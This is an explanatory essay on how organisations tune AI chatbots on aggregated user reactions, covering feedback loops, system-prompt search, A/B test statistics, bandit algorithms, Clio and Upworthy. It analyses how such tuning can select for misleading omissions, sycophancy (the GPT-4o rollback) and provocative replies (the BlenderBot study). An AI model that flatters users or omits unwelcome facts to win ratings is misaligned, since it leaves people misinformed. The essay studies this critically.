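# When deployers optimize AI messaging on aggregated user reactions

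## How an organisation tunes its AI's messages on user reactions

Companies, public bodies and political campaigns use AI systems to answer questions, send text messages and write advertisements. The *deployer* is the organisation that offers such a system to people and decides what it is for, whether or not it built the underlying model. A deployer can record how people react to the messages and use the totals to decide how the system will answer the next person. Advertisers were already comparing versions of a message a century ago by counting the coupons that readers sent back, and Google ran its first randomised test of a search page in 2000. With a language model, though, the deployer tests a way of answering, and the system then uses the winning version in thousands of conversations that nobody wrote in advance.

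In an invented example, a water utility raises its prices by 12%, partly to pay for pipe repairs and partly to cover the cost of its debt. The utility has two versions of the answer its chatbot gives when customers ask why their bill went up. Version A gives both reasons. Version B mentions only the repairs, though nothing it says is false.

### One turn of the loop

After the chatbot answers, the customer reacts, perhaps by pressing a thumbs-down button or asking the same question again in angrier words, and software logs the reaction. The utility pools the logs of many customers so that staff can see what share of the people who asked about the price rise left unhappy. Someone then changes the chatbot's answer, and the software logs how the next customer reacts to the new one.

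*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one such full cycle at the chip company NVIDIA, whose internal chatbot serves more than 30,000 employees. The paper calls the stages monitor, analyse, plan and execute, after an older IBM scheme for software that adjusts itself. In the first three months, staff gave a thumbs-down to 495 answers, out of roughly 26,000 questions if the usual 2,000 a week held. The engineers then looked for the component at fault. A question about vacation days in Canada, for example, had gone to the part of the system that holds public-holiday calendars, when the answer was in the company's policies. Such routing errors explained 26 of the 495 complaints. About 3% more came from a component that rewrites questions before searching. It had turned "RESS planning team" into a resource-planning team, although RESS stands for Real Estate &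 Site Services. The engineers retrained both the router and the rewriting component, and the new router cut the delay at the routing step by 70%.

But the two faults together account for fewer than one in ten complaints. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer without showing why, and users who add a comment sometimes misidentify the problem.

### Four things the deployer can change

The utility could get from version A to version B by changing any of four things, and it does not control them all equally.

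| What changes | Who controls it | How the utility could arrive at version B |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted message | The deployer | Rewrite the fixed text on the price rise so that it mentions only repairs |
| The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins | The deployer | Add an instruction to explain the rise by the repairs |
| The documents the model draws on | The deployer | Take the page about the company's debt out of the collection |
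| The model's *weights*, the numbers inside it that training adjusts | Whoever holds the weights, often a lab or a vendor | Train on customers' ratings until answers leave the debt out |

Organisations still use a good deal of scripted text. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that in campaign texting, a person almost always writes the opening message and the AI takes over once the voter replies.

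The system prompt reaches further, because it applies to every conversation at once. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, a paper from Meta, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) call it a "central control mechanism" and point out that a deployer who tunes it may have only one aggregate score per prompt, such as a satisfaction or retention rate, with no record of which answers did well or why. In their method, a language model reads the prompts tried so far and their scores, proposes a few traits on which the prompts differ, such as how firmly they demand careful handling of uncertainty, and rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on each trait. A statistical model then estimates which untried mixture of traits might score well, the language model writes prompts to fit, and the deployer tests them and repeats the process. With six batches of five prompts, the method beat four rivals overall. The experiments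 scored prompts on exam-style benchmarks, so they don't show how the method performs when the score is user satisfaction, although Lin and colleagues note that in practice scoring often requires large tests on live users.

A system prompt is also quick to change. When OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, while restoring the previous model took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

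Many chatbots search a collection of documents before answering and pass the best matches to the model, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, works this way. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), announced its launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The chatbot runs on a Claude model from Anthropic, but GDS chooses the documents. In October 2025 it included about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages, according to GDS's *DSIT*, an official record of how the chatbot works. Staff also set weights that rank some types of page above others in the search, as GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. A fact missing from such a collection will rarely reach the user, regardless of the system prompt.

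Reactions can also change which documents the AI uses. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 human support agents judged the AI's draft replies while serving customers. The agents picked the better of two drafts and flagged any policy or guide that the AI should have had but didn't. Retraining on these judgements, from more than 5,000 cases, raised the share of relevant documents that the search found from 63% to 71%, and the time between updates fell from three months to weeks. These reactions came from trained staff, who know the policies and can notice when one is missing, which most customers can't do.

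A deployer that rents its model can rarely change the model's weights. The Government Digital Service, for example, does not train the Claude model behind its chatbot. Some labs have sold *fine-tuning*, in which a customer pays for further training on its own examples. But OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

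A company that wants to control the weights can start from a model that anyone may download. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its model on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to its *Composer 2.5*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into training scores and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%.

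A vendor between the AI lab and the deployer may also do the training. Intercom sells companies a customer-service agent, Fin, whose core model used to come from the big labs. By March 2026, practically all of Fin's English chat and email conversations ran on a model that Intercom had trained itself, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026). The training data included millions of support interactions, according to Fin's product page. A utility that bought Fin could still choose which documents it uses, but Intercom would hold the model's weights.

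### Pooled reactions and single conversations

Tuning on pooled reactions differs from the way a chatbot adapts to one person within a conversation. If a customer writes "I can't follow this", the model gives a simpler explanation because its input includes the earlier messages. Another customer who asks the same question an hour later still gets the original explanation. When an organisation pools reactions, one customer's complaint does little for that customer, who has usually left by the time anyone reads it, but together with thousands of others it changes the messages everyone receives afterwards.

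An organisation can use the same log to respond to one user and to improve the service as a whole. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for its chatbot, describes a code that groups each user's questions into a history, so that the user can return to an old conversation. Staff also analyse these histories to improve the service, and the records stay on the servers for 12 months even if the user clears them from the phone. Users can see the chatbot adjust to their own messages, but they can't tell from a conversation whether an answer was chosen because it did better than others in an earlier comparison.

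### From reactions to decisions

A *user signal* is any recorded reaction. Some signals are deliberate, like a thumbs-up, and others are by-products of use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list whether the person continues the conversation, the mood of their next message and whether they come back the next day. Deliberate signals tend to be scarce. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports usage data from 641 people but only 45 survey responses for the chatbot's app pilot.

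Each signal is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation cares about. The utility wants its customers to understand their bills, but it can count only thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues call their signals "practical proxies" and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

An *A/B test* compares two or more versions, or *variants*, by their signals. A computer randomly assigns each user to a variant, so the groups being compared are alike, on average, in everything except the variant. If the utility instead ran version A in the week the bills went out and version B a month later, customers might be calmer the second time regardless of what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small number of users before it releases a model, and looks at total thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Smaller deployers can buy tools for this.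 The monitoring company Datadog offers one that compares versions of an AI agent on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

A *reward model* is a second model that predicts how favourably people will react to a message. Han and colleagues trained one on a million past chatbot replies, each labelled by whether the user had answered it with a heart emoji. It estimates the probability that a new reply will get a heart. A developer can use these estimates to screen a new chatbot before anyone uses it, or as the scores in training.

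*Reinforcement learning* uses such scores to train a model. In OpenAI's description, the developer prompts the model, rates its responses, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The rating can combine scores for correctness and safety as well as popularity, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

### Why the utility would want feedback, and why it might then prefer version B

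The utility has good reasons to collect reactions. Its customers may not understand the bill, and someone who didn't know that water companies borrow may not understand "the cost of debt". *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, describes feedback after release as a cheap way to monitor a system at scale, and notes that government regulations and industry guidelines call for it. Logs can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* (Kowalczyk) reports that a British government team read the logs of a chatbot on GOV.UK content and concluded that answering straight away is not always best, since the chatbot can misinterpret what the person needs.

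Suppose version A gets more thumbs-down than version B. Customers may find the sentence about debt confusing, in which case the utility should explain it better. Or they may understand it and resent paying for it, in which case the message was clear. The thumbs-down is the same in both cases. Switching to version B could raise the score either way, and it takes less work than explaining the debt more clearly.

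Version B will not necessarily win, because customers who have read about the debt in the news might mark it down as evasive. But customers who have only the chatbot to go on cannot tell that a reason is missing, so they cannot object. Airbnb's support agents could flag a missing policy because they knew the policies, whereas the utility's customers would have to know its accounts to notice the missing reason. Customers will therefore tend to mark an answer down far more for unwelcome contents than for omissions.

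This can happen without anyone at the utility intending it. An automatic search over system prompts, scored only on satisfaction, could produce an instruction to dwell on the repairs, and staff would see only a rising score. The Airbnb pilot is a small real example of answers becoming more popular while their sourcing got worse, even with expert raters. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the drafts that agents clearly preferred, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the model's citations and those a human chose fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they also took into account whether agents had adopted the draft, the overlap no longer fell, but most of the gain in helpfulness disappeared.

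The Government Digital Service judges changes to its chatbot on six criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness, and aims for each change to improve at least one without harming the rest. Under that rule, version B would pass on accuracy, but it would fail on completeness if someone at the utility had decided beforehand that the answer had to mention the debt.

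## Turning conversations into scores

To compare version A with version B, the utility needs a score for how customers reacted to each answer. It can count ratings, or infer reactions from what customers do and write next. *Conversation analytics*, software that sorts many chat logs by topic, mood or outcome and reports totals, can also show what people ask about. All of these measures leave something out, and the utility will end up choosing its answers based only on what they capture.

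### Ratings from the few who leave them

Most people never rate a conversation. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) studied 8,880 customer-service chats and calls at a global consumer-goods firm over 30 days. Only 537 of them, about 6%, were rated. This matters because the people who rate often differ from those who don't.

Suppose the utility's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations and satisfies the customer in 80% of them. 1% of satisfied customers leave a rating, compared with 4% of dissatisfied ones. The chatbot collects 800 thumbs-up (1% of 80,000) and 800 thumbs-down (4% of 20,000), so the dashboard shows 50% approval.

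The error is easiest to see in odds:

measured odds = true odds × (rating rate of the satisfied ÷ rating rate of the dissatisfied)

Satisfied customers outnumber dissatisfied ones 4 to 1 but are only a quarter as likely to leave a rating, so the measured odds come out even. More data won't fix this. A million conversations would bring in 8,000 ratings of each kind, and the dashboard would still show 50%, with a smaller margin of error. To correct the figure, the utility would have to know both rating rates, and it can't work them out from the ratings because it doesn't know how the silent 98.4% felt.

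The score can also change without any change in customers' opinions. Suppose a redesign of the chat window makes dissatisfied customers half as likely to rate but doesn't affect how often satisfied customers do. Thumbs-down ratings fall to 400 and approval rises to 67%, even though the number of dissatisfied customers is the same.

The bias can also run the other way. At the consumer-goods firm, rated sessions averaged 3.62 out of 5. Hong and Potteiger also had a language model, GPT-4.1, estimate customer satisfaction from every transcript, and its estimates averaged 2.91 across all sessions. The majority who left no rating seem to have been less satisfied than those who did. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model's estimates are rough. They correlated at 0.65 with customers' own ratings, and differed from them by at least two points in 83 of 385 rated chats. Hong and Potteiger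 also work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the estimates. Still, a deployer can't assume it knows in which direction its own ratings are biased.

Users who rate an answer may also share more than they expect. When someone presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). The conversation gives staff a better chance of working out why a user disliked an answer.

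### What people do next

Every conversation produces behavioural data, even if the user never rates it, but that data is ambiguous. A customer who stops writing after one answer may have got what they needed or given up. One who returns the next morning may like the chatbot or still not understand their bill, and a deployer that scores return visits as successes counts both.

An early study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), shows how much depends on which user reaction a developer picks. The researchers used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, between August 2022 and January 2023. They labelled each of the chatbot's messages good or bad by what the user did next. One rule counted a message as good if the user replied at all, another if the reply ran to at least 20 words, and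 another if a mood classifier detected joy in a reply of at least five words. For each rule, they trained a model to predict the label. BlenderBot then drafted 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the model picked the one with the highest score.

Pang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check the chosen replies for controversial or unfriendly content:

| What the predictor selected for | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
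|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original BlenderBot) | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | 17% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 5 words or more | 19% | 9.5% |
| A positive reply of 5 words or more | 9.5% | 6% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for longer conversations tended to make the chatbot more controversial or less friendly, and selecting for users' good mood did the opposite. Pang and colleagues, who had warned that a long reply might be a tirade, suggest that a provocative message can get one more reply from someone who would otherwise have left.

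Human judges still preferred the chatbot tuned for 20-word replies to the original, by 43% to 31%, with the rest tied. A developer who ran only that overall comparison would have shipped the less friendly chatbot as an improvement.

BlenderBot was a small model by today's standards, so the percentages are outdated, but the problem with the cheerful signals may still apply. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also keep people from discussing serious matters. A chatbot tuned for joyful replies would be unlikely to bring up a water company's debt. Meta's researchers later trained on another sign of pleasure, the heart emoji.

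### Mood mistaken for judgement

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels text as positive, neutral or negative, or sorts it into emotions such as anger and joy. The classifiers in the BlenderBot study struggled with very short messages, which is partly why Pang and colleagues required five words.

Longer messages don't reliably reveal whether users are satisfied either, because many dissatisfied people don't show it in what they write. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared users' messages with the dissatisfaction those users reported. In the English conversations, 17.8% of the labels were "dissatisfied", so 17.8% of alarms raised at random would be correct. The detectors that used users' messages beat this by up to 15 percentage points, measured by the share of correct alarms averaged over every setting from strict to lenient. Even the best detector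 would therefore raise, on average, about two false alarms for each correct one.

Saito and colleagues also found that comparing a message with the same person's previous one may help. This could matter a great deal for the utility, because people who ask about a price rise often arrive angry. If a customer opens with "Another 12%? Unbelievable" and is still angry after the answer, a classifier that reads only the last message will count the anger against the answer. The opposite error is harder to spot. A customer who has read version B may write "Fair enough, the pipes do need fixing", and the classifier scores that as a success even though the customer leaves with a wrong idea of where the money goes.

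Hong and Potteiger's results suggest that the utility couldn't rely on a finer score to separate anger at the price from a complaint about the answer. They had GPT-4.1 score each session separately for satisfaction with the agent's handling, the outcome and the product, and for the effort the customer had to make. The scores were highly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.94, and combining them predicted the customer's own rating no better than the single overall score did. Estimated satisfaction with the product, the score that would have to capture anger about the utility's price, only weakly matched what customers reported. Hong and Potteiger still think the breakdown is useful for tracing what drives satisfaction.

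Pooling users' reactions adds another error. Satisfaction models often treat all users as one population, which tends to suppress minority preferences (*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). If most customers want a two-line answer and a few want the accounts, a pooled score will favour the two-line answer.

### Sorting the logs by topic: Clio

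Ratings and moods are tied to particular answers. A deployer may also want to know what its users talk about, but no one can read a million chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose, in which language models process the chats and analysts see only summaries of groups of chats.

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A model answers a set of questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and software directly computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns. Tamkin and colleagues call each attribute a facet. A second model converts each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups similar answers into clusters. Another model then writes a title and a short description for each cluster, based on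 samples from it. Since a large run yields thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to "assistance writing a dark comedy". The analyst can also colour the clusters on a map by another facet, such as how often Claude refused.

Four measures protect privacy. The model leaves out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the finished descriptions and removes those that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the clusters that remained.

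Clio recovered the right category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the utility could afford to sort its whole log.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), researchers now write a fixed list of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. Software then tallies the multiple-choice answers and clusters the open-ended ones. In a pilot in spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai,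 De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats to show that an outsider can sometimes extract private details despite all of Clio's privacy layers, though Anthropic considers attacks of this type extremely difficult in practice.

Whoever runs the system also chooses which protections to apply. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Nothing in the method would stop another deployer from working that way all the time.

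### Opinions nobody meant to report

People know when they are being surveyed, and they can decline. People who ask a chatbot a question are trying to get something done, but their pooled questions still reveal what worries them. The utility's clusters might include customers who ask whether the company is going bankrupt or whether they can withhold payment. If the first group doubled in a month, the utility would know that the debt had become a public issue, perhaps before any pollster did.

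Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the political share reached about 10% on Election Day. Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. A campaign would find that useful because it shows where voters are undecided.

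Outsiders can read such totals too. Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024, but Anthropic has since released usage data by month and by US state. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used that data to compare eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk that totals can expose something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it.

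The totals depend heavily on how the analyst defines the categories. In the state data for April and May, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations. Anthropic's October figure was more than ten times as high. The election was closer by then, but the definitions also differ. The state data includes conversations mainly about politics and public records, while the October figure includes any that touch on politics or social issues.

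Opinions are harder to identify than topics. Anthropic warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even without evidence. In its example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might infer from a request for book recommendations that a user prefers to sit still and so dislikes running. A utility that asked "How does this customer feel about our debt?" would get an answer for every customer, including the thousands who had never thought about it. Anthropic recommends including an explicit option for "nothing notable". It also cautions that the published accuracy figures cover topics, and that the original study did not validate judgements of users' emotional state.

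These summaries influence how the AI behaves. Anthropic's research team uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. In December 2024, when Anthropic published Clio, the software writer Simon Willison quoted an account of one way this happened. According to that account, when the company wanted Claude to refuse less often, staff looked at the topics in Clio, then hired people to write new training examples on those topics and generated synthetic ones. They did not train Claude on the conversations themselves.

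### Whether a good score means that the person understood

Two of the outside studies bear on this indirectly. The Oxford group found that warmth from Claude was associated with a more positive mood in users, and that refusal or disagreement was associated with pushback, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). These correlations are early and rest on Claude's reading of people's feelings. If they hold, a deployer that scores answers by mood will mark down a chatbot for correcting a user who is wrong. The Stanford group found that friction is common and often productive, because it pushes people to clarify what they want and stay engaged. Even people who directed the work closely varied in how much of Claude's output they understood, so a smooth conversation is weak evidence that the user learned anything.

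Users' written complaints can be more informative than their feelings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which examined two public collections of chats, concluded that such remarks are useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree that the signal is noisy. They took complaints from real conversations and set aside the personal ones, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, which left the 48% or so that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. They then had two models revise the faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. The stronger model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, and the weaker one fixed 53% and 26%.

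An AI judge that compares answers in place of users can miss faults in them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on answers they had deliberately damaged, for instance by deleting an essential detail. In the cases where the stronger model had repaired the damage only when it saw the feedback, the judge chose the repaired answer over the faulty one just 55% of the time. In a further test, a model judged less accurately on the questions where it had needed feedback to make the repair itself. An AI judge with no access to the utility's accounts could miss the gap in version B for the same reason that customers do.

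The utility could measure understanding more directly by asking randomly chosen customers, a day after the conversation, why their bill went up. Non-response would remain a problem. But a customer who had read version B and answered "the pipes" would count against that version, even if they had been pleased with the chatbot.

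## Choosing a version by A/B test

Once the utility has chosen a score, such as the share of customers who press thumbs-up, it can compare its two answers in an A/B test. Software randomly assigns each customer who asks about the price rise to version A or B, and shows them the same version if they come back. Because the two groups are otherwise alike on average, any difference in ratings too large to be due to chance comes from the answers.

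Suppose 2.0% of the customers who get version A press thumbs-up, compared with 2.3% of those who get version B. The *lift*, the relative change in the metric, is 15%. This sounds larger than the absolute change, which is three extra thumbs-up per thousand customers.

### How many customers a test needs

With a few hundred customers per version, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Companies commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. For those settings, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula:

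n = 16σ² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people per version, d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ² is the variance of the metric. For a yes-or-no reaction, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who give that reaction.

The derivation of the 16 starts with the standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance and equals σ√(2/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, the utility has to ignore any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A test will detect a true gap of d 80% of the time if d is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Setting d = 2.8σ√(2/n) gives n = 15.7σ² ÷ d², and Kohavi and colleagues round the 15.7 up to 16.

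For the utility, d is 0.003 and p is about 0.0215, midway between the two rates:

16 × 0.0215 × 0.9785 ÷ 0.003² ≈ 37,000

The utility therefore needs about 75,000 customers in total. If 5,000 a week ask about the price rise, the test takes 15 weeks. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many people, while detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% would take about 1,200 per version. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can thus be tuned on differences too small for the utility to detect.

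A test that is too small can also mislead when it finds a winner. With 3,000 customers per version, only gaps of at least 0.73 percentage points would count as statistically significant. If version B won such a test, the utility would report a lift of about 37% or more, when the true figure is 15%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Kohavi and colleagues found an extreme example on a website that publishes test results, a reported lift of 337% for a new landing page, based on 12 conversions from 75 visitors against 3 from 82. Detecting even a 10% lift would have taken 41,642 visitors per version. Kohavi and colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of tests and had never seen a change improve conversions by close to 337%.

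### From a result to a release

A significant result is weaker evidence than many people think, even with enough customers. The share of winners that are real depends partly on how often new ideas work, so a 5% threshold does not mean that 95% of winners are real. About 10% of new ideas work at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads, according to figures that Kohavi and colleagues collected. At that rate, 100 out of 1,000 ideas would be real improvements, and tests with 80% power would detect 80 of them. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5% would win by luck (the other half of the 5% would appear to lose), adding about 22 false winners. About 22% of all winners would therefore be false, or more than half if the tests had 20% power.

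Stopping the test early makes this worse. If staff check the results at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as one version is significantly ahead, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Staff can avoid this by fixing the length of the test in advance or by using a method that allows for repeated checks.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the winning version. Unless the utility already requires every answer to mention the debt, an employee who objects to version B has to argue against its higher score, usually with only their own reading of the answer as evidence.

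### Shifting traffic while the test runs

For the 15 weeks of the utility's test, half of its customers get the less popular answer. A *bandit algorithm* reduces that cost by sending more people to whichever version is ahead. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler with several machines has to find out which pays best while paying for every pull. One common method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. At the utility it would work like this:

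1. For each version, the software counts the customers who pressed thumbs-up and those who didn't.
2. When a new customer asks, the software draws a plausible thumbs-up rate for each version at random. Rates that fit the counts well are more likely to come up. (The draw comes from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the counts plus one.)
3. The software shows the customer the version with the higher draw.
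4. It adds the customer's reaction to the counts and repeats the process with the next customer.

While the counts are small, the draws vary widely and both versions get plenty of traffic. If version A had 20 thumbs-up from 1,000 customers and version B had 23 from 1,000, the next customer would have about a 67% chance of getting version B. With 200 and 230 thumbs-up from 10,000 customers each, the chance would be about 93%.

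The changing split can create a false winner if customers' mood changes too. Suppose the two versions are equally popular, and the software updates the split once a week. In the week the bills arrive, about 1% of customers press thumbs-up. Each version goes to 5,000 people, and by luck version B gets 60 thumbs-up and version A gets 45. The next week, the software sends version B to nine in ten customers. By then people have calmed down and 3% press thumbs-up, so version B collects 270 from 9,000 customers and version A collects 30 from 1,000. Over both weeks, version B's thumbs-up rate is 2.4% and version A's is 1.25%, mostly because version B had a larger share of its customers in the second week, when people were happier. A constant 50/50 split would have avoided this, as would comparing the versions within each week.

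A bandit also works best with reactions that arrive quickly, such as clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If a customer complains to the regulator two months later, the complaint can't affect which version customers are shown in the meantime. And because the software moves customers to version B gradually, there may never be a point at which someone reads the winning answer and approves its release.

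### Selection that nobody intends

Deployers rarely stop after one test. The winner becomes the standard version, staff propose another change, and the next test compares the two. The process resembles natural selection. Changes arise for many reasons, deployers keep those that raise the metric, and traits that help raise it accumulate even if nobody has noticed them. If the metric is return visits, a chatbot can raise it by solving people's problems, by ending every answer with a tempting question, or by hiding doubts that might send the user to a competitor, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes.

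Each test exerts only a little of this pressure, because a decision to keep or discard a change carries at most one bit of information about what users like. A million rated replies used in training carry far more. This is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests alone have changed chatbots' behaviour much so far. But unlike mutations in nature, the changes that companies test are not random. Staff propose what they expect to win, and some candidates have already been trained on user ratings, so the test may simply select what that training was already pushing towards.

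The American website Upworthy tested its articles' headlines and images on visitors before choosing a version to publish widely. By the end of 2013, people were calling it the fastest-growing media company in the world. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) provides an unusually full record of this testing. It covers 32,487 of the site's tests from January 2013 to April 2015, in which software assigned visitors to versions 538 million times. Editors watched the clicks on a dashboard and stopped a test when they were satisfied. Upworthy's staff did not calculate how many visitors a test needed.

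Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, counted positive and negative words in the headlines of 12,448 of these tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Each test compared headlines for the same story, so the result isn't due to bad news being more interesting than good news. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but competing headlines usually differed in more than one word, so some of the effect may come from other features of negative headlines.

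No editor could have discovered this from a single test. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one negative word added about 0.03 percentage points. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take more than two million visitors per headline, and the average version in the archive had about 3,600. At that size, a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equal one in about 55% of tests. An editor who always picked the leader would therefore publish headlines that were slightly more negative than those the writers proposed, without seeing evidence that negativity was the reason.

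Human judgement before and after a test can still limit the effect of selecting for clicks. In the headlines Upworthy tested, positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones, and editors sometimes published a version other than the winner.

Random assignment also failed in some of the archive's tests without anyone noticing at the time. After publication, a scientist pointed out that some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of visitors per version. Matias (2024) identifies the probable cause as a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Between June 2013 and January 2014, the cache seems to have shown everyone the same version for a while and then switched to the next. This may have affected 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results, but an editor who relied on one of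 the faulty tests might have picked the wrong headline.

### Tests that end too soon

Upworthy's later stories drew fewer clicks than its early ones. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. A short A/B test can't distinguish a style's appeal from that of its novelty.

Other problems took years to appear. Publishers copied the headlines, and in March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016 Facebook announced changes that made such headlines less visible in its news feed. A longer test of two headlines would not have predicted this, because the backlash was against the style and would have hurt both versions.

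At the utility, version B might win a two-week test because customers like a simple explanation. If a newspaper then reports how much of the increase goes toward debt, customers who heard only about the pipes may stop trusting anything the chatbot tells them. To check for this, the utility could keep a random tenth of its customers on version A for a year after the release and compare complaints and repeat questions between the two groups.

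### Advertisements that reach different people

The utility controls which customers see which answer in its own chatbot, but if it tests two advertisements on Facebook or Google, the platform decides who sees them. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that the platform first splits the audience at random, so that half can see only ad A and half only ad B. Within each half, an algorithm picks the people it predicts will respond to that ad. The two ads therefore reach different kinds of people, a problem known as divergent delivery.

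Braun and Schwartz saw this happen when they tested job advertisements for the City of Detroit. Women made up 47.4% of the people who saw ads for patrol officers, which showed a man in the foreground, and 52.2% of those who saw ads about a domestic violence unit, which pictured mostly women. The platform reported gender, but it also chose people by many traits it did not report, so the experimenters couldn't correct for the difference.

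Divergent delivery can even reverse the result. Suppose the utility advertises a payment plan with two ads:

| | Clicks from homeowners | Clicks from renters | Who sees the ad | Overall clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 4% | 2% | 20% homeowners, 80% renters | 2.4% |
| Ad B | 3% | 1% | 80% homeowners, 20% renters | 2.6% |

Ad A does better with homeowners and with renters, but ad B wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to homeowners, who click more on either ad.

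Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. Four of the five work for Meta, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack, including the 72 numbers Meta's advertising system uses to summarise each user. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, and in 22% of the comparisons the difference exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful one. The figure was 0.16% in 3,204 of what Meta calls Lift tests, which compare people who can see an ad with a random control group who can't.

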